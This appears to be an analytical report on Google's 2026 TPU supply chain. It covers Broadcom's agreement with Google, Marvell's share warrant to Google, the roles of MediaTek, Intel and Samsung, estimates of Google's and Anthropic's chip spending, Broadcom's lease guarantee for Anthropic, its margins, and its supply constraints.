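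Traffic between pods of 8t chips travels over Virgo, a new Ethernet-scale data-center network that Google built for the 8t. Virgo can connect 134,000 chips and carry up to 47 million gigabits per second between one half of the machine and the other. That is at most about 700 gigabits per second for each chip, compared with 19,200 on the links within the pod, but the network still needs many switches.

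Gupta and Mugazambi don't name the maker of those switches or confirm that they use standard Ethernet chips, but their description suggests how many ports each switch has. Virgo has two layers of switches. In such a network, each lower switch uses half of its ports for machines and half for the upper layer, so switches with k ports can connect at most k²/2 machines. If each TPU has its own port, connecting 134,000 of them takes switches with about 520 ports. Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 handles about 100 terabits per second, enough for roughly 500 ports at 200 gigabits or 1,000 at 100 gigabits. Tan said in June that it was the only Ethernet switch chip of that capacity on the market.

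So the Tomahawk 6 would suit Virgo, though Google could also have several TPUs share a port and use smaller switches. In September, Charlie Kawwas, who runs Broadcom's chip business, said "pretty much all" of the large cloud companies that build XPUs with Broadcom had deployed the Tomahawk 6, according to Statementdog. His remark suggests that Google, the longest-standing of those customers, uses the switch, but he did not name the company.

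If Virgo does use Broadcom's switch chips, Broadcom earns money from racks full of MediaTek's TPUs, since Google designed Virgo to connect the 8t.

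## June to December 2026: Google spreads TPU work over more suppliers

In June 2026 Hock Tan told analysts to expect "some diversity of sources" for Google's TPUs. Over the next six months, Marvell disclosed a contract to make chips that work alongside the TPU, and the Taiwanese technology newspaper DigiTimes relayed reports that Google would also use Intel and Samsung. MediaTek, which was already working on the TPU 8t, would reportedly have a larger role in a later generation. One website reported that Google was working with AMD, but the evidence for this was much weaker.

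None of these companies is publicly known to be taking over all of Broadcom's work. Only Marvell has named Google as the customer in its own filing.

### The reaction to Tan's remark

Two days after the June earnings call, the Taiwanese news site TechNews published an article whose headline begins "Broadcom admits losing TPU orders" (*博通坦言 TPU 丟單，客戶 Google 朝供應商多元化發展*, 2026). It relayed a note from the investment bank Macquarie, whose analysts understood Tan to have conceded that Broadcom was gradually losing part of its share of the TPU program.

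Macquarie's reading is fair, but the headline is overstated. Tan had also said that Broadcom's business with Google would keep growing, which is possible even if Broadcom's share falls. For example, if Google went from buying 2 million TPUs a year to 4 million, and Broadcom's share fell from 95% to 70%, Broadcom's sales would rise from 1.9 million chips to 2.8 million.

There were also rumors in June that a TPU was running late, which J.P. Morgan's analysts rejected. Broadcom began production shipments of the TPU 8i in the quarter that ended on 2 August, so any delay to that chip was probably short. Those shipments don't rule out a delay to the TPU 8t, but Counterpoint Research had expected that chip to enter production only in late 2026 anyway.

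### What Marvell will make for Google

Marvell and Google signed a commercial agreement on 29 July. Marvell's *Form 8-K* (2026) describes it as covering custom chips that "attach to the TPU ecosystem" and lists five kinds:

- AI inference accelerators
- storage controllers, which manage the drives that hold data
- network interface controllers, which connect a server to the data-center network
- memory interface controllers, which connect processors to memory
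- near-memory compute, which does some calculations beside the memory so that less data has to travel

Press accounts date the deal to either 18 or 19 August because Marvell issued Google a warrant on the 18th and filed the report on the 19th. Marvell filed under Item 1.01, which covers material agreements and requires a summary of the main terms. Broadcom had avoided that item in April. Marvell also published most of the warrant but not the commercial agreement, so its prices and volumes, like Broadcom's, are secret.

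Four of the five kinds of chip support a TPU and can't replace it. Marvell divides the custom market into accelerators and "XPU attach" devices, which help accelerators work closer to full capacity. The most likely overlap with Broadcom's business is in the network parts Broadcom supplies under the Supply Assurance Agreement. Marvell's list includes network interface controllers, which supports The Information's 2023 report that Google wanted Marvell to replace Broadcom as the supplier of such chips, although Google may still buy some of them from Broadcom.

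The inference accelerators could be small chips that assist with a particular step, or they could do much the same work as the TPU 8i, which Broadcom supplies. Futurum's *Marvell Attaches Across Google's TPU Stack With a Warrant Vesting Toward $120B* cites earlier reports that Google was discussing two chips with Marvell, an inference TPU and a memory-processing chip to work beside existing TPUs. It also suggests that Marvell would suit a Google project called Frozen v2, which The Information had described.

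Frozen v2 would build the structure of Google's Gemini models permanently into the silicon but allow Google to update the weights. Google's engineers reportedly expect it to produce 6 to 10 times as many tokens per unit of power as the newest TPUs. They plan to deploy it in 2028, in smaller numbers than the TPU. The risk is that Gemini's structure changes before the chip is ready. Futurum's suggestion that Marvell is the design partner is a guess, since nobody has reported it.

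### How the warrant works

Marvell gave Google a warrant, which is a right to buy new shares from the company at a fixed price. Google can buy up to 58,970,907 shares at $206.58 each, equal to about 6.7% of Marvell's outstanding shares at the time. Buying all of them would cost Google $12.2 billion.

The $12.2 billion is what Google would pay if it chose to buy all the shares under the warrant for cash, not an order for chips. Marvell issued the warrant to Google, as the Reuters story in BNN Bloomberg, *Marvell gives Google option to buy US$12.2 billion stake* (2026), reported. Some reports misdescribed the sum, including *Google Commits $12.2B to Marvell for Custom Silicon* (Hart, 2026), which called it a potential commitment and said Google had issued the warrant to Marvell.

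Google can use the warrant only for shares that have vested, meaning that it has met the conditions for them. Marvell's *Warrant to Purchase Common Stock* (2026) sets these conditions:

1. About 1.36 million shares, or 2.3% of the total, vest in four quarterly installments over the first year, whether or not Google buys anything.
2. The other 57.6 million vest in 240 steps. Each time Marvell's revenue from qualifying chips grows by another $500 million, Google gets the right to about 240,000 more shares.
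3. Only revenue from 1 August 2026 to 29 January 2033 counts.
4. A chip qualifies if Marvell develops it for Google under a written order and Google can decide whether Marvell may sell it to anybody else. The two companies can also agree in writing to add other products.

All 240 steps together require $120 billion of revenue. Marvell's filing describes the purchases that count toward this figure as "discretionary", so it is not an order. Google can also keep buying after the last share has vested.

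Google can either pay cash for the vested shares or take a fraction of them for free. That fraction is (P − 206.58) / P, where P is Marvell's average share price over the previous 30 trading days. If P were $275, Google would receive about 25% of the vested shares. If the whole warrant had vested, that would be 14.7 million shares worth $4.0 billion.

The warrant is therefore best understood as a discount that Marvell gives in shares. The contract supports this reading by requiring Marvell to count Google's purchases before subtracting the warrant's value, which implies that both companies expected some of that value to reduce Marvell's reported revenue.

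| Marvell's share price | Gain to Google on one step of shares | Discount on $500 million of chips |
|---|---|---|
| $206.58 or less | $0 | 0% |
| $230 | $5.6 million | 1.1% |
| $275 | $16.4 million | 3.3% |
| $330 | $29.6 million | 5.9% |

Futurum calculated the discounts at share prices of $230, about the price after the announcement, and $330, roughly the June high. The $275 in the third row was the median analyst price target in late August. Google can wait until August 2033 to use the warrant, so it won't know its discount when it orders the chips.

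### What the warrant encourages each company to do

Google has a reason to favor Marvell when its offer is similar to a rival's, but a discount of a few percent would not outweigh a rival's offer of a 10% lower price or a chip six months earlier. The rule about qualifying chips probably affects Google's choices more directly, because Google normally earns no shares for buying a standard Marvell part but does earn them for buying a custom version that it controls.

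For Marvell, the main attraction is that nearly all of the cost depends on Google buying from it. Marvell pays no cash, and if Google buys nothing, Google gets only the first 1.36 million shares. Marvell's other shareholders bear the cost, because each new share reduces their percentage ownership. Marvell also needs Google's permission to sell a qualifying chip to another customer.

The warrant ties Google's interests to Marvell's only loosely, although Marvell's chief executive, Matt Murphy, told analysts on 27 August that it "further aligns common interests", according to Benzinga's *Transcript* (2026). Google can sell most of the shares as soon as it exercises the warrant, subject mainly to a daily limit of 10% of Marvell's average trading volume. It has to hold the first 1.36 million until November 2027 or until it finishes qualifying a custom chip called Kestrel, whichever comes first.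 The companies haven't said publicly what Kestrel does.

Marvell had already given Amazon a warrant in December 2024 for about 4.2 million shares, most of which also vest as Amazon buys chips (Marvell, 2024). Google's warrant is for 14 times as many shares.

The two companies' deals with Google also reflect different bargaining positions. Tan said Google had made Broadcom a "very substantial" commitment in dollars, and in its April filing Broadcom didn't mention giving Google any shares. Marvell gave Google a right to its shares in the hope of larger orders. Marvell hasn't disclosed a minimum purchase, though its unpublished commercial agreement could contain one.

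### How much business Marvell may get

To earn every share, Google would have to buy an average of about $18.5 billion of qualifying chips a year for six and a half years. Marvell expects total revenue of about $12 billion in fiscal 2027, which ends in January 2027, and $18 billion in fiscal 2028. It is targeting more than $10 billion in custom chip revenue across all customers in fiscal 2029. Even if Google bought $10 billion of qualifying chips that year, only 20 of the 240 steps would vest. Most of the warrant will probably never vest unless Marvell grows far larger.

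Murphy said the warrant covers programs that Marvell had won over the past several years, as well as new and possible future ones. He added that Marvell's existing targets through fiscal 2028 already included the revenue from these programs. The $120 billion therefore can't be used to estimate how much work Google has moved away from Broadcom since April.

Marvell's shares rose 9.8% on the day the Google deal was disclosed, according to SiliconANGLE's *Marvell shares jump 9.8% on Google chip design deal*. Nine days later they fell 8% in early trading, even though Marvell had just raised its forecasts. BNN Bloomberg's *Marvell shares slide* (2026) quoted Morgan Stanley analysts as saying expectations had been higher "mostly because of the Google deal". Murphy expected Google to contribute much more in fiscal 2029, which begins in early 2028.

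The first quarter that counts toward the warrant ended around the end of October. EconoTimes' *Marvell Q3 Revenue Hits Record $3.16 Billion* (2026) gives Marvell's total revenue for that quarter, and Google's qualifying chips would have had to make up about 16% of it for even one step to vest. The warrant requires Marvell to report the count to Google, so how much investors learn will depend on Marvell's public filings. Futurum hoped the warrant would let outsiders follow Google's purchases every quarter.

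### MediaTek and the tenth-generation TPU

MediaTek's part in the TPU 8t is close to confirmed, but reports about its future with Google seemed to conflict. In June, Liu's DigiTimes article *Google's TPU diversification challenges MediaTek and other ASIC partners* (2026) reported that Google's search for new suppliers was putting pressure on MediaTek. In August, Liu's *Google's TPU v10 turns multi-vendor, deepening MediaTek's ASIC role* (2026) reported that Google would use several companies for the tenth-generation TPU and that MediaTek would do more.

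Both could be true. If Google chose its own factories and packaging firms, MediaTek would manage less production but could still take on more of the design. This is only one possible explanation, since neither company has described how they would divide the work.

Google already uses two companies for the eighth generation, so "multi-vendor" must mean something more for the tenth, such as a third company or several companies working on the same chip. If Google keeps announcing a generation each year, the tenth will come in 2028, when MediaTek expects the first revenue from its second custom chip. The timing fits Liu's report but doesn't confirm it, because MediaTek didn't name the customer or the generation.

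Broadcom's agreement does not obviously prevent any of this, since it isn't exclusive.

### Intel, Samsung and AMD

Liu's June article also cited reports that Google would use Intel's packaging for its next-generation product and planned to have Samsung make some of the wafers. DigiTimes is an established trade newspaper, but its account was secondhand, and neither arrangement appears in a public filing by the companies involved.

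Intel's method is called embedded multi-die interconnect bridge (EMIB). A large chip needs thousands of wires between its dies, finer than an ordinary package can hold. Chipmakers commonly put all the dies on a large sheet of silicon that carries the wires. Intel instead sets small silicon bridges into the package, only where two dies meet. This uses less silicon, and it would give Google an alternative to TSMC's packaging, which has been in short supply.

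Intel would still need other companies to design the dies, make the wafers and supply the memory. The designer would have to plan for Intel's packaging method early, because it affects where the connections on each die go. Intel would therefore compete mainly with TSMC's packaging lines. It could also take some packaging work from Broadcom, but if packaging limits deliveries, Intel's capacity could help Broadcom sell more chips.

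Samsung would enter one step earlier, as a foundry. No foundry other than TSMC is confirmed to have made a TPU. Moving a die to Samsung would require a new layout, because each foundry has its own transistors and rules for placing them. This would give the design partner more work, at least at first. Google could limit that work by moving only a smaller die, such as the input/output die, and keeping the arithmetic die at TSMC.

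Hart wrote that Google was reportedly working with AMD on designs that combine a CPU and a TPU. Hart's article doesn't identify the source of the report, and it reverses the issuer and recipient of the Marvell warrant. AMD supplies the host processors for the TPU 8tx, but that doesn't show that it helps design any TPU.

| Company | Where it enters | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Chip development, production and network parts | Confirmed in its own filing |
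| Marvell | Separate chips used with TPUs, including inference accelerators | Confirmed in its own filing |
| MediaTek | Input/output die and some physical design for the 8t | Tan confirmed that MediaTek has a version; analysts and newspapers reported the details |
| MediaTek | A larger role in the tenth generation | Reported by DigiTimes |
| Intel | Packaging finished dies | Reported by DigiTimes, citing other reports |
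| Samsung | Making wafers | Reported by DigiTimes, citing other reports |
| AMD | Designing a combined CPU and TPU | Rumor |

### What Google gains

A second supplier can save Google money even on the chips it doesn't make. As an invented example, suppose Google spends $20 billion a year on TPUs and moves $5 billion of that work to a company that charges 10% less. Google saves $500 million. If Broadcom then cuts its prices by 5% to avoid losing more work, Google saves another $750 million on the remaining $15 billion. A small role for MediaTek or Marvell could therefore be worth a lot to Google. Futurum also expects the Marvell agreement to give Google more power over Broadcom's prices.

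How much TPU work Google can threaten to move to other suppliers depends on the minimum it has committed to spend with Broadcom. If that minimum is close to what Google would have spent anyway, the threat is weak until Google's needs grow. Prices for some TPU generations may also be fixed already.

Using more suppliers could also get Google more chips. MediaTek has its own allocation of TSMC's packaging capacity, but this helps Google only if the capacity would otherwise have gone to another company's chips, rather than to Broadcom for TPUs. Intel and Samsung have their own factories, so they would add capacity that doesn't depend on how TSMC divides its output.

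The third benefit is insurance against a failed or late design. If each supplier has a 20% chance of being six months late, a company with one supplier has a 20% chance that all its chips will be late. If it splits the work equally between two suppliers whose problems are unrelated, that chance falls to 4%, but there is a 32% chance that half the chips will be late. The average number of late chips is the same either way, so Google would mainly be avoiding the worst case, in which a finished data center has no new chips.

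In practice the protection is weaker, because Broadcom and MediaTek both depend on TSMC, and a problem there could delay both. The 8t and 8i are also different chips that could only partly fill in for each other. A large training job, for example, would run less well on the 8i's much smaller pods. Traditional second sourcing, in which two companies make interchangeable parts, would protect Google better, but nobody has reported that Google is doing this with a complete TPU.

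### What it costs

With more suppliers, Google has to pay for more engineering, and its own engineers have to work with each partner. In the example above, Google saved $1.25 billion a year, which would more than cover a second design program costing $400 million a year. At a tenth of the volume, Google would save only $125 million and lose money. This helps explain why Google added suppliers once its orders had become large, even though it had reportedly been unhappy with Broadcom's prices since 2023.

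Splitting the work also means Google buys fewer units of each design. An engineering bill of $400 million adds $100 to the cost of each chip if Google buys 4 million, but $400 if it buys 1 million. Suppliers may offer smaller discounts on smaller orders, and one with less TPU work has less reason to reserve scarce capacity for Google.

Google would have to adapt its software to the 8t and the 8i even if Broadcom supplied both, because the best way to divide a model among chips and schedule their work differs between the two. Additional suppliers add to this work when their chips behave differently for no useful reason, or when a new type of chip, such as a Marvell inference accelerator, needs its own programming tools.

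Google also takes on more coordination. If one company designs the arithmetic die, another designs the input/output die, and a third packages them, a fault in the finished chip could come from any one company's work or from the way the parts fit together. A partner such as Broadcom charges partly for taking responsibility for the whole chip. Google would have to do more of the coordination itself or pay one of the suppliers to do it.

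### Broadcom's answer

Tan doesn't dispute that Google will use other companies, but he says Broadcom will keep winning the most important work because it has better technology and delivers it sooner.

The record supports him for 2026, when Broadcom was shipping two generations of TPU and MediaTek was still bringing its first into production. Marvell doesn't expect Google to contribute heavily until fiscal 2029. A company that needed as many TPUs as possible in 2026 or 2027 had no good substitute for Broadcom.

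His argument is less convincing for the years after that. MediaTek will have worked on a full generation of TPUs by then, and Marvell already makes custom chips for other large cloud companies. Google also gave MediaTek the input/output part of the 8t, a Broadcom speciality. Either Google found MediaTek's circuits good enough, or it accepted somewhat worse ones for a lower price or more capacity. Broadcom could have the best technology and still lose orders if Google decides the advantage isn't worth what Broadcom charges.

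## What the agreement is worth and what had been delivered by autumn 2026

Google's search for other suppliers had no visible effect on Broadcom's sales in 2026. Broadcom's AI revenue was $16.7 billion in the quarter that ended on 2 August, more than triple that of a year earlier. Broadcom (2026) forecast $21.7 billion for the next quarter. These figures cover accelerators and network parts for all its AI customers. Broadcom doesn't publish Google's share, so outsiders can only estimate what the agreement is worth.

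| Quarter ending | AI revenue | Growth from a year earlier | Broadcom's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2026 | $8.4 billion | 106% | $8.2 billion |
| 3 May 2026 | $10.8 billion | 143% | $10.7 billion |
| 2 August 2026 | $16.7 billion | 221% | $16.0 billion |
| 1 November 2026 | Due on 9 December | 236% (forecast) | $21.7 billion |

If the last forecast is right, Broadcom's AI revenue for fiscal 2026 will be about $58 billion, nearly three times the $20 billion of fiscal 2025.

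Custom accelerators accounted for almost all of the increase over the summer, growing from about $6.5 billion in the May quarter to $12.2 billion in the August quarter, while network parts stayed near $4.5 billion. This fits Hock Tan's statement that Ironwood was shipping in high volume to Google and Anthropic, but he didn't say how much went to each. Broadcom has not disclosed how many TPUs it delivered.

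Broadcom's quarterly reports give an upper limit for Google's purchases. Broadcom attributed 45% of its revenue in the May quarter, or about $10 billion, to its five largest end customers, up from 40% a year earlier. If Google accounted for half of that, it was spending at a rate of about $20 billion a year.

In the same report, one direct customer, a distributor, accounted for 42% of revenue, up from 29%. This figure is not Google's share, because the distributor passes the goods on to others. Its purchases rose by about $5 billion in a year when Broadcom's chip revenue rose by $6.6 billion, so many of the AI chips probably go through it.

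### The outlook for 2027 and 2028

In September Tan forecast AI revenue of about $115 billion in fiscal 2027 and $230 billion in fiscal 2028. In June he had said only that the 2027 figure would exceed $100 billion.

The 2027 forecast looks fairly safe. It requires an average of about $29 billion a quarter, a third more than Broadcom expected for the last quarter of fiscal 2026, and Broadcom slightly beat its AI forecast in each of that year's first three quarters. The 2028 forecast requires an average of more than $57 billion a quarter, and much of that depends on two AI companies that need outside financing to pay for the hardware.

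Wheatley (2026), in *Broadcom beats expectations as AI labs double down on custom chips*, reported that Broadcom's shares fell almost 2% because its forecast of $34.8 billion in total revenue for the next quarter was below the $35.03 billion Wall Street expected. In June, Harlan Sur of J.P. Morgan had suggested that Broadcom's AI backlog through the end of fiscal 2027 was $200 billion or more. Broadcom's own figures for the same 18 months add up to about $153 billion. Tan said that demand exceeded the outlook, so both numbers could be right, but he did not confirm Sur's figure.

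### Estimating Google's part

On the September call, Tan put Google's yearly purchases in the tens of billions of dollars, according to Wheatley. Millward reports the figure from the same call as "multiple tens of billions", which implies at least $20 billion a year, but applies it to TPUs in general, which Anthropic also buys.

Tan's other figures allow a rough check. He expected to ship $350 billion of AI chips over two years, for about 30 gigawatts of compute. For 2027, he gave 5 gigawatts for Anthropic and 1.3 for OpenAI, which has its own Broadcom-built accelerator, Jalapeno. The calculation for fiscal 2027 is:

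1. $350 billion ÷ 30 gigawatts ≈ $11.7 billion per gigawatt
2. 5 + 1.3 = 6.3 gigawatts for Anthropic and OpenAI
3. 6.3 × $11.7 billion ≈ $74 billion
4. $115 billion − $74 billion ≈ $41 billion for everybody else

That $41 billion also includes sales to Meta, two customers Broadcom hasn't named, and the buyers of network parts for GPU clusters. Meta's first gigawatt starts shipping only in the second half of 2027, so perhaps $4 billion of Meta's spending falls in the fiscal year. The two unnamed customers had placed orders worth $6 billion by June. If network parts for GPU clusters bring in a guessed $5 billion to $10 billion, that leaves $21 billion to $26 billion from Google.

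The result depends heavily on the price per gigawatt. According to VectorShift's transcript of the June call, Joshua Buchalter of TD Cowen reminded Tan that he had previously spoken of $15 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt.

| Broadcom's revenue per gigawatt | Anthropic and OpenAI in 2027 | Left for everybody else |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $63 billion | $52 billion |
| $11.7 billion | $74 billion | $41 billion |
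| $15 billion | $95 billion | $20 billion |
| $20 billion | $126 billion | Less than nothing |

The top of Buchalter's range can't be right for 2027 unless Anthropic and OpenAI receive much less than Tan said. The older figures may have assumed that Broadcom would sell whole racks, which contain many parts made by others, but by June it was selling only chips.

Tan's remarks about the price don't fully agree. He told one analyst in June that dollars per gigawatt were relatively stable, then told Buchalter that Broadcom's content per gigawatt would increase with each generation, as chips gained more dies, memory and built-in processor cores. A two-year average may therefore overstate the price in 2027 and understate it in 2028. A gigawatt of Jalapeno may also cost more or less than a gigawatt of TPUs.

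The timing is uncertain too. Tan warned that customers might not deploy all 30 gigawatts within the two years, because chips ship before customers switch them on. Some of the revenue in fiscal 2027 will therefore be for gigawatts that start up in 2028. But fiscal 2027 closes around the end of October, and Tan expected shipments in 2027 to be heaviest late in the year. If a quarter of the 6.3 gigawatts shipped in November and December, only about $55 billion of that revenue would fall in the fiscal year, leaving $60 billion for the others.

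A second method avoids the fiscal year by counting gigawatts over the whole two years. Anthropic is due to get 15 of the 30, and Meta 3. OpenAI gets about 6.3, if the "more than 5 gigawatts" that Tan also mentioned are for 2028. That leaves 5.7 gigawatts, or about $67 billion, for Google and the two unnamed customers. Subtracting $6 billion for those two leaves about $30 billion a year for Google. This assumes that Tan's 30 gigawatts included Google's own orders, as the size of the $350 billion figure suggests.

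Both methods give an estimate of $20 billion to $30 billion a year for Google's purchases, though the true figure could easily be $10 billion higher or lower. That would be several times the $6 billion to $9 billion that Omdia estimated for 2024 and about seven to ten times J.P. Morgan's estimate for 2023. The estimate also fits Tan's statement that Anthropic was on track to replace Google as Broadcom's largest XPU customer in 2027.

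At that rate, Google would pay Broadcom $100 billion to $150 billion between 2027 and 2031. This estimate assumes that purchases stay level, but Google's needs could grow, or it could give more of the work to MediaTek and Marvell. The amount Google is contractually bound to spend could be much smaller than the estimate.

The only official number of a similar size is the $119.6 billion increase in Broadcom's firmly committed revenue between February and May. That total also covers other customers, so the similarity may be a coincidence. The timing of the revenue is more informative, because about $85 billion of the increase was expected more than a year away, as one would expect from a contract covering several generations of chips. In February, Broadcom expected to record about a third of its $45.0 billion in committed revenue within 12 months, which left $30 billion for later. In May, it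 expected to record about 30% of $164.6 billion within 12 months, which left $115 billion.

### Anthropic's gigawatts

A large part of Broadcom's TPU revenue will come from chips that Google designed but does not buy. Anthropic rents some TPUs from Google's cloud and gets others through Broadcom, an arrangement that began with Anthropic's rack orders in 2025.

Broadcom has described the next stage of this arrangement differently each time:

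| When | What Broadcom said Anthropic would get |
|---|---|
| April 2026 | About 3.5 gigawatts through Broadcom, starting in 2027 |
| June 2026 | Over 1 gigawatt in 2026, and another 5 starting in 2027 |
| September 2026 | 1 gigawatt of Ironwood in 2026, 5 gigawatts of TPU 8i in 2027, and a further 10 gigawatts in 2028 |

The 2026 gigawatt doesn't explain the difference between 3.5 and 5 gigawatts, because Tan counted it separately in June. The order might have grown, but Tan said the 5-gigawatt agreement was the one from April.

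Broadcom's April *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) describes the 3.5 gigawatts as "part of the multiple gigawatts" of TPU capacity that Anthropic had committed to. A better explanation may therefore be that the full commitment was 5 gigawatts, with 3.5 coming through Broadcom and 1.5 through Google's cloud. Broadcom would probably supply the chips for both parts, so Tan could reasonably describe all 5 as Broadcom's business. This reading fits all three statements, but Broadcom has not confirmed it.

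The further 10 gigawatts are less certain. Millward's report includes them in Tan's expectations but mentions no signed contract for them. At $11.7 billion per gigawatt, they would bring Broadcom about $117 billion, half of its AI outlook for fiscal 2028.

Under a condition Broadcom also attached to the April deal, the amount of expanded capacity Anthropic uses is "dependent on Anthropic's continued commercial success". Broadcom didn't define success or explain what happens without it. The plain meaning is that Anthropic may take less if its sales disappoint, so the deal is a weaker commitment than a fixed order would be. Broadcom has good reason to warn its shareholders, since Anthropic can pay for several gigawatts only if its revenue keeps growing quickly.

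The condition matters to Broadcom because of Anthropic's size. At $11.7 billion per gigawatt, five gigawatts would be about $58 billion, half of Broadcom's AI revenue in fiscal 2027. If Broadcom's other businesses stay at their current level, Anthropic alone would account for about 35% of total revenue, not far below the 45% that came from the five largest customers combined in early 2026.

Google and Anthropic together would buy roughly $80 billion to $90 billion of TPUs and related parts from Broadcom in 2027, or about three quarters of Broadcom's AI revenue. Broadcom therefore depends much more on the TPU program than on Google's own orders.

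Adding Anthropic's $58 billion to the value of Google's agreement would be a mistake. Google is a party to the Anthropic collaboration but doesn't use the capacity. Neither company has said what Google earns when Anthropic gets TPUs through Broadcom, or whether those chips count toward the amount Google promised to spend.

### Who pays for Anthropic's racks

Google can pay for its TPUs out of its own profits, but Anthropic needs help paying for the ones it uses. In June Tan announced a financing program with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to provide more than 20 gigawatts of compute by the end of 2028 for AI companies including Anthropic and OpenAI. He said some of these companies might otherwise have difficulty getting Broadcom's technology.

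The first part, or tranche, is worth $35 billion. Apollo provided it, and it closed in June. Broadcom's quarterly report does not name the customer, but chief financial officer Amie Thuener said in September that the tranche was for Anthropic's first gigawatt. The arrangement works roughly as follows:

1. Broadcom supplies chips for the racks and records the sale as chip revenue.
2. Apollo takes over agreements to buy the finished racks, along with the leases to Anthropic.
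3. Anthropic pays to use the racks over five years.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom has to cover the lease payments, up to a maximum of $29 billion.

Broadcom calls the fourth step a backstop. The amount at risk rises as racks go into service and falls as Anthropic pays. If Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks, which would reduce its loss.

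On 3 June an analyst asked Tan about a "backstop" in the Anthropic deal. Tan corrected him, saying that Broadcom was providing the chips and compute capacity and that "it wasn't backstop in that sense". That may have been accurate for the April agreement, which he was talking about, but Broadcom signed the $29 billion guarantee five days later.

The guarantee is large compared with what Broadcom earns from the deal. At the average price, Broadcom sells about $12 billion of chips for one gigawatt, and its gross profit on them might be $7 billion or $8 billion. An early default could cost it several times that profit. The racks would still be worth something, but only a company with software for TPUs, most obviously Google, could easily use them. Their resale value would also probably be low, because a collapse in Anthropic's business could well coincide with weaker demand for AI computing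 in general.

Broadcom could survive this loss. It had $24.0 billion in cash on 2 August and generated $13.7 billion after capital spending in the quarter. Losses on a much larger program would be harder to absorb. If every gigawatt cost $35 billion, 20 gigawatts would cost $700 billion, and guarantees on the same terms would reach $580 billion. The guarantee in the June report covers up to $29 billion and doesn't commit Broadcom to backing the rest of the program. But investors who received a guarantee for the first tranche may well ask for one on the next.

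In the same report, Broadcom warns that large AI customers may be unable to pay for what they need and that financing arrangements could expose it to defaults. This exposure is the main reason TPU revenue from Anthropic is riskier than that from Google. Both customers could reduce their orders, but as far as is publicly known, Broadcom has guaranteed payments only for Anthropic.

### Why TPUs lower the gross margin

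Gross margin is the percentage of revenue left after subtracting the direct cost of the goods. TPUs have a lower gross margin than most of Broadcom's products because they contain expensive parts that Broadcom buys from other companies, especially high-bandwidth memory.

Suppose, for illustration, that Broadcom sells a chip without memory for $6,000 and that it costs $1,800 to make. The gross profit is $4,200, a margin of 70%. Broadcom then adds memory that costs $3,000 and charges $3,600 for it. The price is now $9,600 and the cost is $4,800, so the gross profit on each chip rises to $4,800 but the margin falls to 50%.

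This is why Tan told analysts in September to "stop focusing on gross margin" and look at operating margin, which also subtracts research, sales and administration. Those costs hardly grew while revenue nearly doubled:

| | Quarter to 3 August 2025 | Quarter to 2 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.0 billion | $29.6 billion |
| Gross margin | 78.4% | 75.0% |
| Operating expenses | $2.04 billion (12.8% of revenue) | $2.10 billion (7.1%) |
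| Operating margin | 65.5% | 67.9% |

These are Broadcom's adjusted figures, which leave out employees' stock awards and the cost of writing down past acquisitions. With both included, the operating margin was 54%, up from 37%.

Tan's argument is right for the past year, but it will get weaker. Operating expenses are already only 7% of revenue. If revenue doubled again and expenses stayed the same, the operating margin would gain 3.5 points. A larger fall in gross margin would more than cancel that gain. Broadcom forecast an operating margin of 66% for the quarter ending 1 November, about two points lower than in the previous quarter.

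In June, Kirsten Spears, then chief financial officer, attributed the expected fall in gross margin to a changing mix between software, with a margin of 93%, and chips, with a margin of about 70%. She said the fall did not reflect a structural change in chip margins, although she later agreed that TPUs would put pressure on them.

Chip margins appear to have fallen. If software kept its 93% margin in the August quarter, the chip division's gross margin was about 67%, down from 69.5% in May. If the chip margin had stayed at 69.5%, Broadcom's overall gross margin would have been about 76.4% instead of 75.0%. So roughly two thirds of the drop in the overall margin since May came from within the chip business, where XPUs had become a much larger share of sales. Applying the same method to Broadcom's forecasts gives a chip margin of about 65% for the quarter to 1 November.

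If gross margins on XPUs and on Broadcom's other chips stayed the same between the two quarters, the May and August figures would fit margins of roughly 62% on XPUs and 75% on the other chips. A small change in either margin would move the estimate by several points, and margins on TPUs may differ from those on other XPUs. A 62% margin would be high for a product that contains so much bought-in memory, and would help explain why Google wanted other suppliers.

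### What could delay deliveries

Broadcom needs wafers, packaging, substrates and memory to make TPUs, and its customers need buildings, power and other equipment to use them. A shortage of any one of these can hold up the rest.

Broadcom depends on TSMC for wafers. In June Tan said he had secured the wafers and high-bandwidth memory Broadcom needed for 2026 and 2027 and was working on 2028 and 2029. By September he had said Broadcom also had the supply for its 2028 outlook. It is unclear how firm these arrangements are, since Broadcom still said in its June report that it generally has no long-term capacity commitments from its manufacturers. Broadcom also buys more than three quarters of its manufacturing materials from five suppliers, some of which have no substitute.

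Broadcom's purchase commitments rose from $54 million to $128.1 billion in the three months to 3 May as it prepared for larger orders. Of that total, $55.2 billion was for fiscal 2027 and $72.9 billion was for fiscal 2028.

Some of these commitments may not have been for chips. At current margins, the chips behind $115 billion of AI revenue would cost Broadcom about $40 billion, which is less than it had committed to spend in fiscal 2027 alone. Broadcom may have been buying early for 2028, or the total may have included racks that Apollo took over in June. If Anthropic or Google ordered less than Broadcom expected, Broadcom would be left with any chip parts it had committed to buy. It might find another use for memory, but probably not for finished TPUs.

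To ease the shortage of substrates, Broadcom was preparing to make its own in Singapore. Charlie Kawwas said the company had also expanded production of lasers for optical links and would expand it further over the next two years. Broadcom expected its capital spending to rise from $532 million in the August quarter to $1.4 billion in the next, partly to add this kind of capacity.

Memory can delay a project even when Broadcom has enough of it. Millward reports that Broadcom doesn't supply memory to customers, but that the memory shortage could still stop them from deploying its products. This probably refers to the ordinary memory in the host servers, so it doesn't necessarily contradict Tan's remarks about securing high-bandwidth memory. Customers have to get the server memory elsewhere, and a rack can't run without it even if all of its TPUs are in place.

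Finding sites with power may be the hardest problem, because Broadcom can do little about it. Tan said in June that customers were ordering earlier than before because they also had to arrange power and buildings. He stressed that the new AI orders that quarter were not for immediate delivery, and admitted that some delivery dates were only what customers hoped for.

In September Tan gave two reasons for not forecasting more. He said demand exceeded the outlook and Broadcom would work to improve supply, but he also said the company could ship significantly more and was worried about whether customers could install the chips in time. The supply of parts may be the tighter limit for some products, and customers' sites for others. Either way, Tan forecast what he thought customers could receive and use, which was less than they wanted.

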